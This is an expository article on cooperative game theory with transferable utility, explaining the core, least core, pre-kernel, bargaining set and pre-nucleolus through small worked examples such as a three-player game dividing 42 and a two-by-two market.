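# The pre-nucleolus and pre-kernel of cooperative games with transferable utility

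## Coalitions, payoffs and complaints

Cooperative game theory studies people who can make binding agreements. It starts from what every possible group could earn if its members worked together, and leaves out the moves of individual players. When everyone together earns more than they could apart, they have to agree on how to divide the earnings. The pre-kernel and the pre-nucleolus are two mathematical answers to that question, and both grew out of work in the 1960s. The pre-kernel balances the claims of every two players against each other. The pre-nucleolus makes the largest complaint of any group as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

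### Worths and payoffs

A *TU game* (short for "transferable utility") consists of a finite set N of players and a number v(S) for every subset S of N. Each subset is a *coalition*, and v(S) is its *worth*, the most its members can earn together without help from outsiders. The empty coalition has worth 0. The full set N is the *grand coalition*, which is usually assumed to form, so the players have v(N) to divide.

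The survey *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) uses a three-player game that can be solved by hand. Write v(S) for the amount that the players in coalition S earn together, and N for the coalition of all three. A player alone earns nothing, and the larger coalitions earn v(12) = 20, v(13) = 30, v(23) = 40 and v(N) = 42.

The worths often come from a practical problem. *Cooperative Game Theory* (Grabisch, 2021) gives the example of three cities that need a connection to a power plant. Separate lines would cost 100, 140 and 130, or 370 in total, while one shared network would cost 150. The worth of a coalition is the money its members save by building together: 90 for cities 1 and 2, 100 for cities 1 and 3, 120 for cities 2 and 3, and 220 for all three. Dividing the cost of the network fairly is then equivalent to dividing the savings of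 220 fairly.

A payoff vector x assigns an amount x_i to each player i, and x(S) is the sum of the amounts assigned to the members of S. If x(N) = v(N), so that the players divide exactly what they have earned, x is a *pre-imputation*. A pre-imputation can give players less than they could earn alone. In the three-player game, (50, −4, −4) is a pre-imputation because it adds up to 42, but players 2 and 3 could each earn 0 alone. An *imputation* is a pre-imputation that gives each player at least what that player can earn alone, which in this game means at least 0.

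### What transferable utility assumes

Describing a coalition by a single number is a strong simplification that works only if the members can split that number in any way they like. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, trace this to two assumptions. The rules must let players pay each other money, and each player's utility must have the form u_i(outcome) + money. An extra dollar then adds the same amount of utility whatever the outcome and however much money the player already has. Economists call this the absence of income effects.

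In a game with transferable utility, only money changes hands. Each player's utility moves one for one with money, so a payment looks like a transfer of utility. People sometimes take the name to mean that utility itself is transferred, a reading Kaneko and Wooders reject. Writing down v(S) also doesn't require comparing one person's happiness with another's, though some of the solutions that theorists later apply to v may well require it.

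A voting example from the same chapter shows how much side payments affect the possible outcomes. Three voters choose between two proposals by majority. The first is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3. The second is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If the voters may pay each other, they have 20 to share and can reach (5, 5, 10), with voters 1 and 2 each giving 5 to voter 3. If the rules forbid payments, the only possible outcomes are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). A TU game describes only the case with payments, although the voters' preferences are the same in both cases.

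Kaneko and Wooders defend the assumption about tastes as an approximation that holds when the sums at stake are small relative to the players' incomes, but they warn that it becomes doubtful in large games whose solutions need big transfers. Chiappori and Gugl (2020), in *Transferable utility and demand functions*, worked out exactly what the assumption requires in a household that buys both private and shared goods. For any fixed amounts of the shared goods, each member's utility, on a suitable scale, must rise linearly with that member's private spending, at the same rate for everyone. They consider this restrictive but not extreme. The main drawback, in their view, is that the group's members cannot differ very much from each other.

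### Excess, and a game with no core

The *excess* of a coalition S at a payoff vector x is

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S),

what the coalition could earn alone minus what it gets. A positive excess is a complaint in the ordinary sense: the members are receiving less than they could make without the others. A negative excess means that the coalition is doing better inside the agreement than outside it. At any pre-imputation the grand coalition and the empty coalition both have excess 0, so only the coalitions in between matter.

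Suppose the three players split their 42 equally, at (14, 14, 14).

| Coalition | Could earn alone | Gets | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| {1, 3} | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 20 | 28 | −8 |
| {1}, {2} and {3} | 0 each | 14 each | −14 each |

Players 2 and 3 have a serious grievance. They could walk away with 40, and the equal split offers them 28.

The literature uses both signs for the excess. Iñarra and colleagues define it as x(S) − v(S) and interpret it as the coalition's welfare. *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) also uses this sign, so its players maximise the smallest excess instead of minimising the largest. Both conventions give the same solutions. From here on, excess means v(S) − x(S), as in Maschler, Peleg and Shapley's *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games* (1967), so a large excess is bad for the coalition.

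The *core* is the set of pre-imputations at which no coalition has a positive excess. At such a point no group can gain by leaving. Driessen (1991), in *A Survey of Consistency Properties in Cooperative Game Theory*, credits the concept to Gillies and finds the idea already present in the Tennessee Valley Authority's treatment of how to allocate its costs. It is the most natural test of a stable agreement, and the three-player game fails it. A core point would have to satisfy

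x_1 + x_2 ≥ 20, x_1 + x_3 ≥ 30, x_2 + x_3 ≥ 40.

If we add the three inequalities, each player's payoff appears twice on the left, so twice the total payoff must be at least 90, and the total at least 45. The players have only 42 to divide, so the core is empty.

Another way to see this is to suppose that each pair works together for half a day. Each player then works one full day, and the pairs earn half of 20, half of 30 and half of 40, for a total of 45. This is more than the grand coalition earns in a full day. A *balanced collection* is a collection of coalitions with positive weights such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1. The three pairs, with a weight of ½ each, are an example. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a game has a non-empty core exactly when no balanced collection has weighted total earnings greater than those of the grand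 coalition.

### The least core

When some coalition must have a complaint, we can look for the payoffs that make the largest complaint as small as possible. In the three-player game, the pairs are worth 90 in total. However the players divide the 42, the pairs' payoffs add up to 84, because each player belongs to two pairs. The excesses of the three pairs therefore always add up to 6, so at least one pair has an excess of 2 or more. The largest excess is smallest when every pair has an excess of exactly 2. The pairs then receive 18, 28 and 38, which happens only at (4, 14, 24). The single players have no complaint there, since their excesses are −4, −14 and −24.

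The *least core* is the set of pre-imputations at which the largest excess of any coalition, leaving aside N and the empty set, is as small as possible. It goes back to Shapley and Shubik (1966), who relaxed the core in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* while studying markets whose traders lack the convex preferences that economists usually assume. One can think of the relaxation as a charge on each coalition that leaves. In the three-player game, with a charge of 2, no coalition would gain by leaving the division (4, 14, 24). With any smaller charge, some coalition would gain by leaving, whatever the division. *Least cores in energy community games* (2025) uses the least core because a game's core may be empty.

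The least core does not always determine a single division, though. Suppose four players form two separate partnerships, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Each partnership earns 1 when both partners are present, and no other cooperation adds value. The largest excess can be no smaller than 0, and reaching 0 requires paying each partnership a total of 1. The largest excess is the same whether player 1 gets 0.5 or 0.01 of that total.

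### Convex and zero-monotonic games

In a *convex game*, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. Equivalently, v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for every two coalitions S and T. The three-city game is convex. City 3 saves nothing alone, but it adds 100 when it joins city 1, 120 when it joins city 2, and 130 when it joins both. The contributions of the other two cities also never fall as the coalition grows.

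Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the core of a convex game is never empty and has an especially regular shape. It can also be inconveniently large. The core contains both (100, 120, 0) and (0, 90, 130) as divisions of the cities' saving of 220, so City 3 could get nothing or more than half, and no coalition could gain by leaving.

A *zero-monotonic game* meets the much weaker condition that a player who joins a coalition adds at least what that player can earn alone. Grabisch's glove game is a small example. Players 1 and 2 each own a right glove, player 3 owns a left glove, and a pair sells for 1. Any coalition with a pair earns 1, and every other coalition earns 0. No player lowers a coalition's earnings by joining, so the game is zero-monotonic. But it is not convex, because player 1 adds 1 to player 3 alone and adds nothing to players 2 and 3 together. The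 core is the single point (0, 0, 1). If player 1 got anything, players 2 and 3 would have less than 1 between them and could earn more by selling their own pair.

Most games in applications are zero-monotonic. The class includes every *superadditive* game, meaning one in which any two coalitions with no member in common earn at least as much together as apart. The class is slightly wider, as a four-player example shows. Suppose each player earns 0 alone and every coalition of two or more earns 1. This game is zero-monotonic but not superadditive, because two separate pairs earn 2 in total while the grand coalition earns 1. The game with 42 to divide is also zero-monotonic, so a zero-monotonic game can have an empty core.

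### Solutions that always exist

The core may be empty, as with the 42, or harsh, as with the gloves, or so large that it leaves most of the dispute unsettled, as with the cities. People who have to divide a sum need an answer in all these cases, which is the main reason for wanting a solution that exists for every game and, preferably, picks one point. The best-known candidate is the Shapley value, which pays each player the average of what that player adds when the players arrive in random order. It can lie outside the core even when the core is not empty, as in the glove game, where it is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Someone who cares most about stability will want a rule that picks a point in the core whenever the core is not empty, and Iñarra and colleagues recommend the nucleolus for this reason.

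Davis and Maschler (1965) introduced the kernel in *The kernel of a cooperative game*. They acknowledged its weaknesses as a prediction of what real people would agree to, and included an example in which its prediction "seems frustrating". Schmeidler (1969) introduced the nucleolus in *The nucleolus of a characteristic function game*. Both solutions choose among imputations, so both give each player at least what that player could get alone.

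The pre-kernel and the pre-nucleolus drop that minimum and choose among all pre-imputations. According to Orshan and Sudhölter (2011), in *Nonsymmetric variants of the prekernel and the prenucleolus*, they began as auxiliary tools and became important in their own right, largely because simple axioms can justify them. Dropping the minimum also makes the mathematics easier, and often doesn't change the solution. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1977), in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*, found that the kernel and the pre-kernel coincide in every zero-monotonic game. Iñarra and colleagues regard the versions without the minimum as the true concepts and leave off the prefix, so readers have to check which version an author means by "nucleolus".

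## The pre-kernel: balanced claims between every two players

Suppose two people can earn 100 together and nothing apart. Neither has a stronger claim than the other, so the natural split is 50 each. If one of them could earn 20 alone, that person would expect the 20 plus half of the remaining 80. The pre-kernel extends this reasoning to larger games, where what a player can get without a particular partner depends on who else would join and how much those others already receive.

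### The maximum surplus

Take two players i and j at a pre-imputation x. Player i wants money from j and needs an argument. The strongest one available is a coalition that includes i, leaves out j, and has as large an excess as possible. The *maximum surplus* of i over j is that excess:

s_ij(x) = max { v(S) − x(S) : S contains i but not j }.

This is the most that i could gain by leaving with other players if j stayed behind and i's partners accepted what they already get at x. If it is negative, its size is the least that i would lose by leaving. In *The cooperative game theory foundations of network bargaining games*, Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2010) call this number the power of i over j.

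The *pre-kernel* is the set of pre-imputations at which s_ij(x) = s_ji(x) for every two players i and j.

The equal split of 42 in the three-player game fails this test. Player 1 can cite the coalition {1, 3} against player 2, with an excess of 2, while player 2 can cite {2, 3} against player 1, with an excess of 12. If player 1 gives 5 to player 2, the division becomes (9, 19, 14) and both surpluses become 7. But player 3 now has a surplus of 7 over player 1, while player 1's surplus over player 3 is −8. The new division is therefore not in the pre-kernel either, because the surpluses must be equal for every pair of players at once.

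The division (4, 14, 24) does so.

| Players | Best coalition for the first | Best coalition for the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {1, 3}: 30 − 28 = 2 | {2, 3}: 40 − 38 = 2 |
| 1 and 3 | {1, 2}: 20 − 18 = 2 | {2, 3}: 40 − 38 = 2 |
| 2 and 3 | {1, 2}: 20 − 18 = 2 | {1, 3}: 30 − 28 = 2 |

Working alone would give every player a weaker claim. According to Iñarra and colleagues, no other division of the 42 is in the pre-kernel. The pre-kernel is never empty, because it always contains the pre-nucleolus.

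The payoffs here follow the order of the players' contributions. Player 3 adds at least as much as player 2 to any coalition that contains neither of them, and player 2 compares with player 1 in the same way. Maschler and Peleg (1966), in *A Characterization, Existence Proof and Dimension Bounds for the Kernel*, proved that payoffs in the kernel always respect this order. The proof for the pre-kernel is short. Suppose player k always adds at least as much as player l but gets a smaller payoff. Then k could replace l in the coalition that gives l the strongest claim against k. The coalition's worth would not fall, but its members' total payoff would, so its excess would rise. Player k would therefore have a stronger claim against l than l has against k, and the division would not be balanced. Two players who add the same amount to every coalition must therefore get the same payoff.

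### Splitting the difference

The balance condition is the two-person rule in disguise. Let d_i be the most that player i could keep by hiring any players other than j at their current pay:

d_i = max { v({i} ∪ Q) − x(Q) : Q contains neither i nor j }.

Then s_ij(x) = d_i − x_i, and equating the two surpluses gives

x_i = d_i + ½ (x_i + x_j − d_i − d_j).

In the pre-kernel, any two players divide their combined payoff so that each gets the value of their outside option plus half of what remains after both outside options are subtracted. At the payoffs (4, 14, 24), players 1 and 2 share 18. Player 1 could hire player 3 for 24 and keep 6 of the 30 they would earn together, while player 2 could hire player 3 for 24 and keep 16 of 40. These outside options total 22, which is 4 more than the 18 they share, so each player gets 2 less than their outside option.

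When the core is not empty, the rule has a geometric meaning, which Maschler and colleagues described in 1977. At any core point, two players can shift money between them, with everyone else's payoff fixed, for some distance in either direction before a coalition gains by leaving. The core point belongs to the pre-kernel exactly when it is the midpoint of that range for every two players.

Suppose player i gives an amount δ to player j, starting from a division x in the core. A coalition containing both players, or neither, gets the same total as before. A coalition with i but not j gets δ less, so its excess rises by δ. The new division stays in the core as long as the largest of these excesses, s_ij(x) + δ, is at most 0. Player i can therefore give j at most −s_ij(x), and likewise j can give i at most −s_ji(x). The division x is the midpoint of the range of possible transfers when these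 two amounts are equal, which is the pre-kernel condition.

In an example from Iñarra and colleagues, three players earn nothing alone, but together they can earn v(12) = 4, v(13) = 3, v(23) = 2 and v(N) = 6. The only pre-kernel point is (3, 2, 1). If player 3 keeps 1, the other two share 5. Player 1 needs at least 2, or players 1 and 3 would leave to earn 3. Player 2 needs at least 1, or players 2 and 3 would leave to earn 2. Player 1 can therefore get anything from 2 to 4, and the pre-kernel gives the midpoint, 3.

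The midpoint property extends to games with an empty core if each departing coalition must pay a charge, as in the least core. In the game with 42 to divide, if the charge is 5 and player 3 is held at 24, player 1 can have anything from 1 to 7, and 4 is again the midpoint. Any given division is stable under a large enough charge, so every pre-kernel point is a midpoint in this sense.

### Two sellers and two buyers

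In the examples so far, only one division has satisfied the balance conditions, but many can. Bateni and colleagues give the example of a market with two players on each side. Here players 1 and 2 are the sellers and players 3 and 4 are the buyers. Each seller has one item, each buyer wants one, and each trade creates a gain of 1, so all four together earn 2.

If each seller gets a and each buyer gets 1 − a, for any a from 0 to 1, a seller and a buyer together get 1, which is what they could earn by themselves, so every such pair has an excess of 0. No coalition has a higher excess, because a member without a trading partner adds pay but no earnings. For any two players, each can form a seller-buyer pair that excludes the other. Sellers 1 and 2 can each trade with buyer 3, and the two buyers can each trade with seller 1. For seller 1 and buyer 3, the pairs are seller 1 with buyer 4 and buyer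 3 with seller 2. Every maximum surplus is therefore 0, so every division (a, a, 1 − a, 1 − a) is in the pre-kernel.

At a = 0 the buyers keep everything, and at a = 1 the sellers do. Bateni and colleagues consider such an outcome unfair, since the four players can be relabelled to put any one in the place of any other without changing the game. They expect each player to earn ½ and cite laboratory experiments by Charness and colleagues that confirmed this.

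The midpoint result explains why the pre-kernel contains every core point here. Suppose seller 1 gives buyer 3 a small amount while the other two keep their payoffs. Seller 1 and buyer 4 now have less than 1 between them and would do better to trade with each other. If buyer 3 gives money to seller 1 instead, the same is true of buyer 3 and seller 2. No two players can shift any money between them without leaving the core, so the range is a single point, which is trivially its own midpoint. Moving from (0, 0, 1, 1) to an equal split requires both buyers to give up money and both sellers to receive it, and checking two players at a time cannot detect that this move is available.

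### The shape of the pre-kernel

In the market, the pre-kernel is a line segment, which is convex because any point between two of its members also belongs to it. But the pre-kernel of a game need not be convex. One example has two teams of four players. All eight players together earn 16. A smaller coalition earns 5 if it has at least three members of one team and at least one of the other, and otherwise earns nothing.

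Paying everyone 2 is balanced, and so is paying one team 1 each and the other 3 each. In the second division, a low-paid player working alone has an excess of −1. A high-paid player working alone has an excess of −3, but can raise it to −1 by joining three low-paid players, since the four would earn 5 together and currently get 6. The division halfway between these two, which pays the teams 1.5 and 2.5 each, is not balanced. A low-paid player working alone has an excess of −1.5, while the best coalition for a high-paid player has an excess of 5 − 7 = −2. The pre-kernel consists of the equal division and two separate segments, on which one team gets between 0 and 1 each and the other gets the rest.

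The pre-kernel consists of finitely many convex pieces. If we choose a coalition to be i's best against j for each player i and each rival j, the balance conditions become linear equations, and the requirement that no other coalition does better becomes a set of linear inequalities. The solutions form a convex set, possibly empty, and there are only finitely many ways to choose the coalitions. Meinhardt (2018) calls such coalitions "most effective" in *On the Single-Valuedness of the Pre-Kernel*.

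With four players there are 12 ordered pairs and 4 possible coalitions for each, so there are more than 16 million ways to choose one coalition per pair. Nearly all of these choices contribute nothing to the pre-kernel. Maschler and Peleg computed the kernels of many four- and five-player games and never found one with more than four pieces.

They also showed that in a game with n players, a piece of the kernel has dimension at most n − [log₂(n − ½)] − 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. For three players this bound is 0, so the kernel can contain only isolated points. For four players it is 1, so the segment in the two-by-two market has the highest dimension a four-player kernel can have. For 100 players it is 92, while the set of all divisions of v(N) has 99 dimensions, so in a large game balancing every pair may leave the division largely undetermined.

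### Objections and counter-objections

The kernel grew out of another solution, the *bargaining set*, which Aumann and Maschler introduced in the early 1960s. The bargaining set starts from the idea that an agreement can be stable even if a group could earn more by leaving, because someone else may be able to block the group's plan.

An *objection* of player i against player j at x consists of a coalition that contains i but not j, and a division of its worth that gives every member more than x does. A *counter-objection* consists of a coalition that contains j but not i, and a division of its worth that gives members of both coalitions at least what the objection offers them and its other members at least what they get at x. A division x is in the bargaining set if every objection at x has a counter-objection.

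At the equal split of 42, player 3 can object against player 1 by offering player 2 half of the 40 they would earn together. To counter, player 1 would have to give player 2 at least 20 and keep at least 14, but players 1 and 2 earn only 20 together, so the objection stands. At (4, 14, 24), player 1 can object against player 2 by proposing 5 for player 1 and 25 for player 3. Player 2 can counter by offering player 3 the same 25 and keeping the other 15 of the 40 they would earn together, which is more than the 14 player 2 has now.

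Such an answer exists at every pre-kernel point. Suppose i objects against j with a coalition S. The members of S can gain at most e(S, x) in total over their payoffs at x. Since the surpluses are equal, j has a coalition T without i whose excess is at least e(S, x). T can therefore match the gains of anyone in both S and T and give its other members what they already get. So, if we drop the individual minimum from both solutions, the bargaining set contains the pre-kernel.

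The bargaining set often contains much more than the pre-kernel. When two people can earn 100 together and nothing apart, neither can raise an objection to (100, 0), because a player alone earns nothing. Every division that gives both at least 0 is therefore in the bargaining set, but only (50, 50) is in the pre-kernel. Maschler and colleagues proved in 1967 that the bargaining set of a convex game is exactly its core. The three-city game is convex, so its bargaining set is the whole core, whereas its pre-kernel contains only (56⅔, 76⅔, 86⅔).

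*The quasi-prekernel for cooperative games* (Kong, Peters and Sun, 2026) introduces the quasi-prekernel, which contains the pre-kernel and is narrower than several versions of the bargaining set.

### Doubts about the bargaining story

Every objection to a pre-kernel division has an answer, which is a reason to accept the division. But this is true of every division in the bargaining set, so it gives no reason to prefer those in the pre-kernel. Maschler and Peleg admitted in 1966 that the arguments for such a preference were "not too convincing" and that the kernel represented at most a very restrictive type of negotiation. The case for exact balance therefore has to be based on the surpluses themselves.

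It is reasonable for each player to cite only their best coalition, since a person can leave with only one group at a time and has no reason to mention a weaker alternative. But under this rule, a player with twenty equally good alternatives has no stronger claim than a player with one, and the number of members who must be persuaded to join a coalition doesn't matter. The rule also assumes that allies are passive. In the glove game, players 1 and 2 own right gloves and player 3 owns the only left glove. Player 3 can threaten player 1 with a deal with player 2 at player 2's current payoff. If player 1 gets anything, that threat outweighs any claim player 1 can make in return. The same holds for player 2, so the only balanced division is (0, 0, 1). Two real owners might agree not to undercut each other, but the surplus doesn't account for such an agreement because their coalition earns nothing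 by itself.

Many of the threats would also hurt the player who makes them, since nobody gains by leaving at a core point. In the game with 6 to divide, (4, 1, 1) is in the core, and player 2 has no objection. Yet player 2's surplus over player 1 is 0 and player 1's surplus over player 2 is −2, so their claims are unbalanced in player 2's favour. Player 2 can argue only that player 1 would lose more from a breakdown. This argument is familiar in bargaining, but it is persuasive only if both players already think that they should stand to lose the same amount.

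The same coalition can also support several claims at once. At (4, 14, 24), players 2 and 3 both cite {2, 3} against player 1, and each counts the full excess of 2, though the coalition could distribute it only once. The game with two teams is more troubling. When each member of one team gets 1 and each member of the other gets 3, a high-paid player can match a low-paid player's claim by citing a coalition with three other low-paid players. The low pay of those three makes the coalition's excess relatively large, which strengthens the claim of a player who already gets three times as much as each of them.

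Balanced claims are therefore better read as a test of an existing agreement, because they are incoherent as an account of threats that everyone makes simultaneously. In this test, any two players may reopen the division of what they jointly receive while everyone else's payoff stays fixed. The agreement survives if no two players would change it, so nobody has to collect on two claims at once. This reading doesn't explain how the players reached the agreement, and the two-by-two market shows how much the test can leave undecided.

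A remaining objection is that setting s_ij equal to s_ji compares one person's utility with another's. Maschler and Peleg said that the kernel reflects a balance of power if payoffs are in units of utility that can be compared between people. Serrano (1997), in *Reinterpreting the kernel*, showed that the comparison is unnecessary by treating each pair's dispute as a bargaining problem in which the outside options determine the terms. In the game with 6 to divide, players 1 and 2 can move between (2, 3) and (4, 1), and the pre-kernel gives them the midpoint, (3, 2). If player 2's utility is measured in units half the size, the endpoints become (2, 6) and (4, 2). The surpluses are no longer numerically equal, but the midpoint, (3, 4), is the same division of the money.

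## The pre-nucleolus: the largest complaints made as small as possible

The balance conditions compare players two at a time, and in the two-by-two market they do not determine the split between sellers and buyers. The pre-nucleolus depends on the complaints of all coalitions. When several divisions tie on the largest complaint, we compare their second-largest complaints, and so on.

### Comparing lists of complaints

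For a pre-imputation x, list the excesses of all coalitions except N and the empty set from largest to smallest. With n players the list has 2ⁿ − 2 entries, so with three players it has six. *Lexicographic order* ranks two such lists the way a dictionary ranks words. The list with the smaller number at the first place where they differ comes first. The pre-nucleolus is the pre-imputation whose list comes before all others.

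Iñarra and colleagues compare three ways of dividing the 42 in the three-player game.

| Division | Excesses, largest first |
|---|---|
| (14, 14, 14) | 12, 2, −8, −14, −14, −14 |
| (4, 24, 14) | 12, 2, −4, −8, −14, −24 |
| (4, 14, 24) | 2, 2, 2, −4, −14, −24 |

At the equal split, players 2 and 3 together have a complaint of 12, so player 1 should give something up. If player 1 gives 10 to player 2, players 1 and 3 together then have a complaint of 12. The new list also begins 12, 2, but its third entry is −4 instead of −8, so this division is slightly worse than the equal split. If player 1 gives the 10 to player 3 instead, the division is (4, 14, 24) and the largest complaint falls to 2. This is the only point in the least core, so every other division has a larger first entry, and (4, 14, 24) is the pre-nucleolus.

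In an example from Grabisch, making the largest complaint as small as possible fixes only player 1's payoff. Each of three players can earn 4 alone, the pairs earn v(12) = 8, v(13) = 12 and v(23) = 16, and all three together earn 24. At (8, 8, 8) the largest excess is 0, for the coalition {2, 3}. Taking money from player 1 and giving it to players 2 and 3 lowers this excess but raises that of {1}, and the two are equal at −2 when player 1 gets 6. Players 2 and 3 then have 18 to share. Giving more of it to player 2 lowers the excess of {2} but raises that of {1, 3}. The largest remaining excess is smallest when player 2 gets 8, where both equal −4, so the pre-nucleolus is (6, 8, 10).

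Under lexicographic order, cutting the largest complaint from 12 to 11.9 justifies any increase in the smaller ones that leaves them at or below 11.9. Only the ranking of the excesses matters, so applying the same increasing function to all of them leaves the pre-nucleolus unchanged. Dornai and Pintér (2024), in *TU-games with utilities*, let each coalition have its own increasing function, which can change the solution. For example, dividing each excess by the number of members in the coalition gives the per-capita pre-nucleolus.

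### Existence

The set of pre-imputations is unbounded, since one player's payoff can rise without limit while another's falls, and a minimum over an unbounded set may not exist. Grabisch deals with this by choosing any pre-imputation, calling its largest excess μ, and keeping only the pre-imputations with no excess above μ. Each discarded pre-imputation has a largest excess greater than μ, so none of them could be the pre-nucleolus.

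In the remaining set, each player i gets at least v({i}) − μ. The payoffs add up to v(N), so each player's payoff also has an upper limit, and the set is bounded. It also contains its boundary, so it is *compact*. A continuous function always reaches its minimum on a non-empty compact set.

The largest excess is a continuous function of the payoffs, so some divisions make it as small as possible, and these divisions again form a compact set. Within that set we minimise the second-largest excess, then the third-largest, and so on. These excesses are continuous too, which the lecture notes *Cooperative Games* show by writing the k-th largest excess as the smallest maximum we can get by crossing k − 1 coalitions off the list. After finitely many steps at least one division is left, and its list of excesses comes first in the lexicographic order.

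### Uniqueness, and the midpoint of the market

Suppose two different divisions, x and y, both had the first list. Some player would get different amounts at x and y, so at least one coalition would have different excesses. Let t be the highest excess for which the set of coalitions with that excess at x differs from the set at y. Any coalition whose excess is above t at either division has the same excess at both. The two sets at t differ, but they are the same size because x and y have the same list.

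At the midpoint z = ½(x + y), the excess of each coalition is the average of its excesses at x and y, so the excesses above t are the same as at x. Among the remaining coalitions, only those with excess t at both x and y have excess t at z, and there are fewer of these than there are coalitions with excess t at x. The rest have excess below t at z. The list at z therefore comes before the list at x, which contradicts the assumption that x had the first list.

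In the two-by-two market, for example, a pre-kernel division gives each seller a and each buyer 1 − a. Its excesses are as follows.

| Coalitions | Excess of each |
|---|---|
| The four pairs of one seller and one buyer | 0 |
| Each seller alone; both sellers with one buyer | −a |
| Each buyer alone; both buyers with one seller | −(1 − a) |
| Both sellers | −2a |
| Both buyers | −2(1 − a) |

The sorted lists at a = 0.2 and a = 0.8 are identical, though the entries belong to different coalitions. Both lists begin with four zeros, followed by four entries of −0.2. At the midpoint, a = 0.5, the list also begins with four zeros, but the next entry is −0.5.

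No other division does better than the midpoint. The market splits into two seller-buyer pairs that together earn the full 2, so the largest excess can't be negative. It is 0 only if every seller-buyer pair gets exactly 1, which leaves only the divisions in the table. For these, the fifth entry of the list is the larger of −a and −(1 − a), which is smallest at a = ½. The pre-nucleolus therefore gives everyone ½, which is what Bateni and colleagues expected the players to earn.

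Iñarra and colleagues report a more general form of this balance, due to Llerena and colleagues. In markets where everyone buys or sells one unit, the most dissatisfied buyer and the most dissatisfied seller have equal complaints at the nucleolus. Here the complaints are −(1 − a) and −a, which are equal only at a = ½.

Symmetry gives a shorter argument. The pre-nucleolus is a single point and doesn't depend on the players' names, so if we can relabel the players to put any one in the place of any other without changing the game, they must all get the same amount. Orshan and Sudhölter (2003), in *Reconfirming the Prenucleolus*, use such a game with an empty core. Four players sit in a circle. Each pair of neighbours earns 1, all four together earn 0, and every other coalition earns −2. The pre-nucleolus therefore gives everyone 0. At every point on the segment from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (−1, 1,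 −1, 1), each pair of neighbours gets 0 in total and has the largest excess, 1. For any two players, each belongs to a pair of neighbours that leaves out the other, so all these points are in the pre-kernel. The pre-nucleolus is again the midpoint of a segment, but here every division on the segment gives some coalitions less than they could earn on their own.

The uniqueness proof requires that different payoffs always produce different excesses. In *Cooperative Games Lecture 6*, Airiau first uses convexity to show that only one set of excesses can be best, then shows that only one division produces it. The second step can fail when the worths are uncertain. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, study players who sign a contract before they know how much each coalition will earn. Suppose there are two equally likely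 states of the world and the players care only about expected payoffs. Player 1 could pay player 2 an extra 1 in one state and get it back in the other. This would change the contract but not the expected payoffs or the complaints based on them, so many contracts can tie for best.

### The least core and the core

The pre-nucleolus is always in the least core, because its list has the smallest possible first entry. The nucleolus, which also guarantees each player at least what that player can earn alone, needs an extra condition. Maschler and colleagues established that it lies in the least core when the game is zero-monotonic.

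The pre-nucleolus uses the later entries to choose among the payoffs in the least core. In the game with two separate partnerships, each worth 1, the least core requires only that each partnership get 1 in total. If player 1 gets p and player 2 gets 1 − p, the next complaints in their partnership are −p and −(1 − p), and the larger of these is smallest when p = ½. The same is true of players 3 and 4, so the pre-nucleolus pays each player ½.

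An example from *Cooperative Games* has an empty core and a least core with more than one point. Players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 1, 2 and 1 alone, the pairs earn v(12) = 2, v(13) = 3 and v(23) = 5, and all three together earn only 4. The excesses of {1} and {2, 3} always add up to 2, so the largest excess is at least 1, and it can equal 1 only if player 1 gets nothing. Player 2 can then get anything from 1 to 2, and player 3 gets the rest of the 4. The next-largest excess is the larger of 2 − x₂ and x₂ − 1, which is smallest at x₂ = 1½. The pre-nucleolus is therefore (0, 1½, 2½), which gives player 1 less than the 1 they could earn alone.

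When the core is not empty, it contains the pre-nucleolus. No coalition has a positive excess at a core point, while the list for any division outside the core begins with a positive number. Every core point's list therefore comes before the list of any division outside the core, so the pre-nucleolus, whose list comes first, must be in the core.

In the three-city game, the savings that the pairs could make on their own add up to 310. Each city belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' payoffs always add up to twice 220, or 440, and their excesses add up to −130. The pre-nucleolus makes each of these excesses −43⅓, which gives the payoffs (56⅔, 76⅔, 86⅔), so every pair gets 43⅓ more than it could save on its own. In the glove game the core is a single point, so the pre-nucleolus has to be that point, (0, 0, 1), which gives the owners of the right gloves nothing.

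### Why the pre-nucleolus is in the pre-kernel

Suppose that at some division x, player i has a larger surplus over player j than j has over i, so that s_ij(x) > s_ji(x). Move half the difference,

δ = ½ (s_ij(x) − s_ji(x)),

from j to i. Coalitions that contain both players, or neither, have the same excess as before. For a coalition with i but not j, the excess falls by δ, so it is now at most s_ij(x) − δ. For a coalition with j but not i, the excess rises by δ, so it is now at most s_ji(x) + δ. These two limits are the same number, halfway between the old surpluses and therefore below s_ij(x).

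Before the transfer, at least one coalition with i but not j had an excess of exactly s_ij(x). The transfer lowers that excess and raises no other excess to that level. All entries above s_ij(x) are unchanged, so the new list comes before the old one, and x can't have been the pre-nucleolus. At the pre-nucleolus, s_ij and s_ji must therefore be equal for every pair of players i and j, which is the definition of the pre-kernel.

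For example, at the equal split of 42, moving 5 from player 1 to player 2 changes the list from 12, 2, −8, … to 7, 7, −8, … . The surpluses of players 1 and 3 are still unequal, so another transfer can improve the list.

Since every game has a pre-nucleolus, the pre-kernel is never empty. Iñarra and colleagues mention another proof, based on the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, a result from topology that mathematicians often use to show that an equilibrium exists.

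The argument doesn't work in reverse. In a division that balances every pair of players, no transfer of this kind is available, but a transfer among more players may still improve the list, as in the market at a = 0.2.

### Kohlberg's criterion

There are infinitely many divisions, so we cannot check whether a division x is the pre-nucleolus by comparing it with the others one by one. Kohlberg (1971) found a test that uses only the excesses at x. For each threshold α, the test involves the collection of all coalitions, other than N and the empty set, whose excess at x is at least α. Then x is the pre-nucleolus exactly when, for every α, this collection is either empty or balanced.

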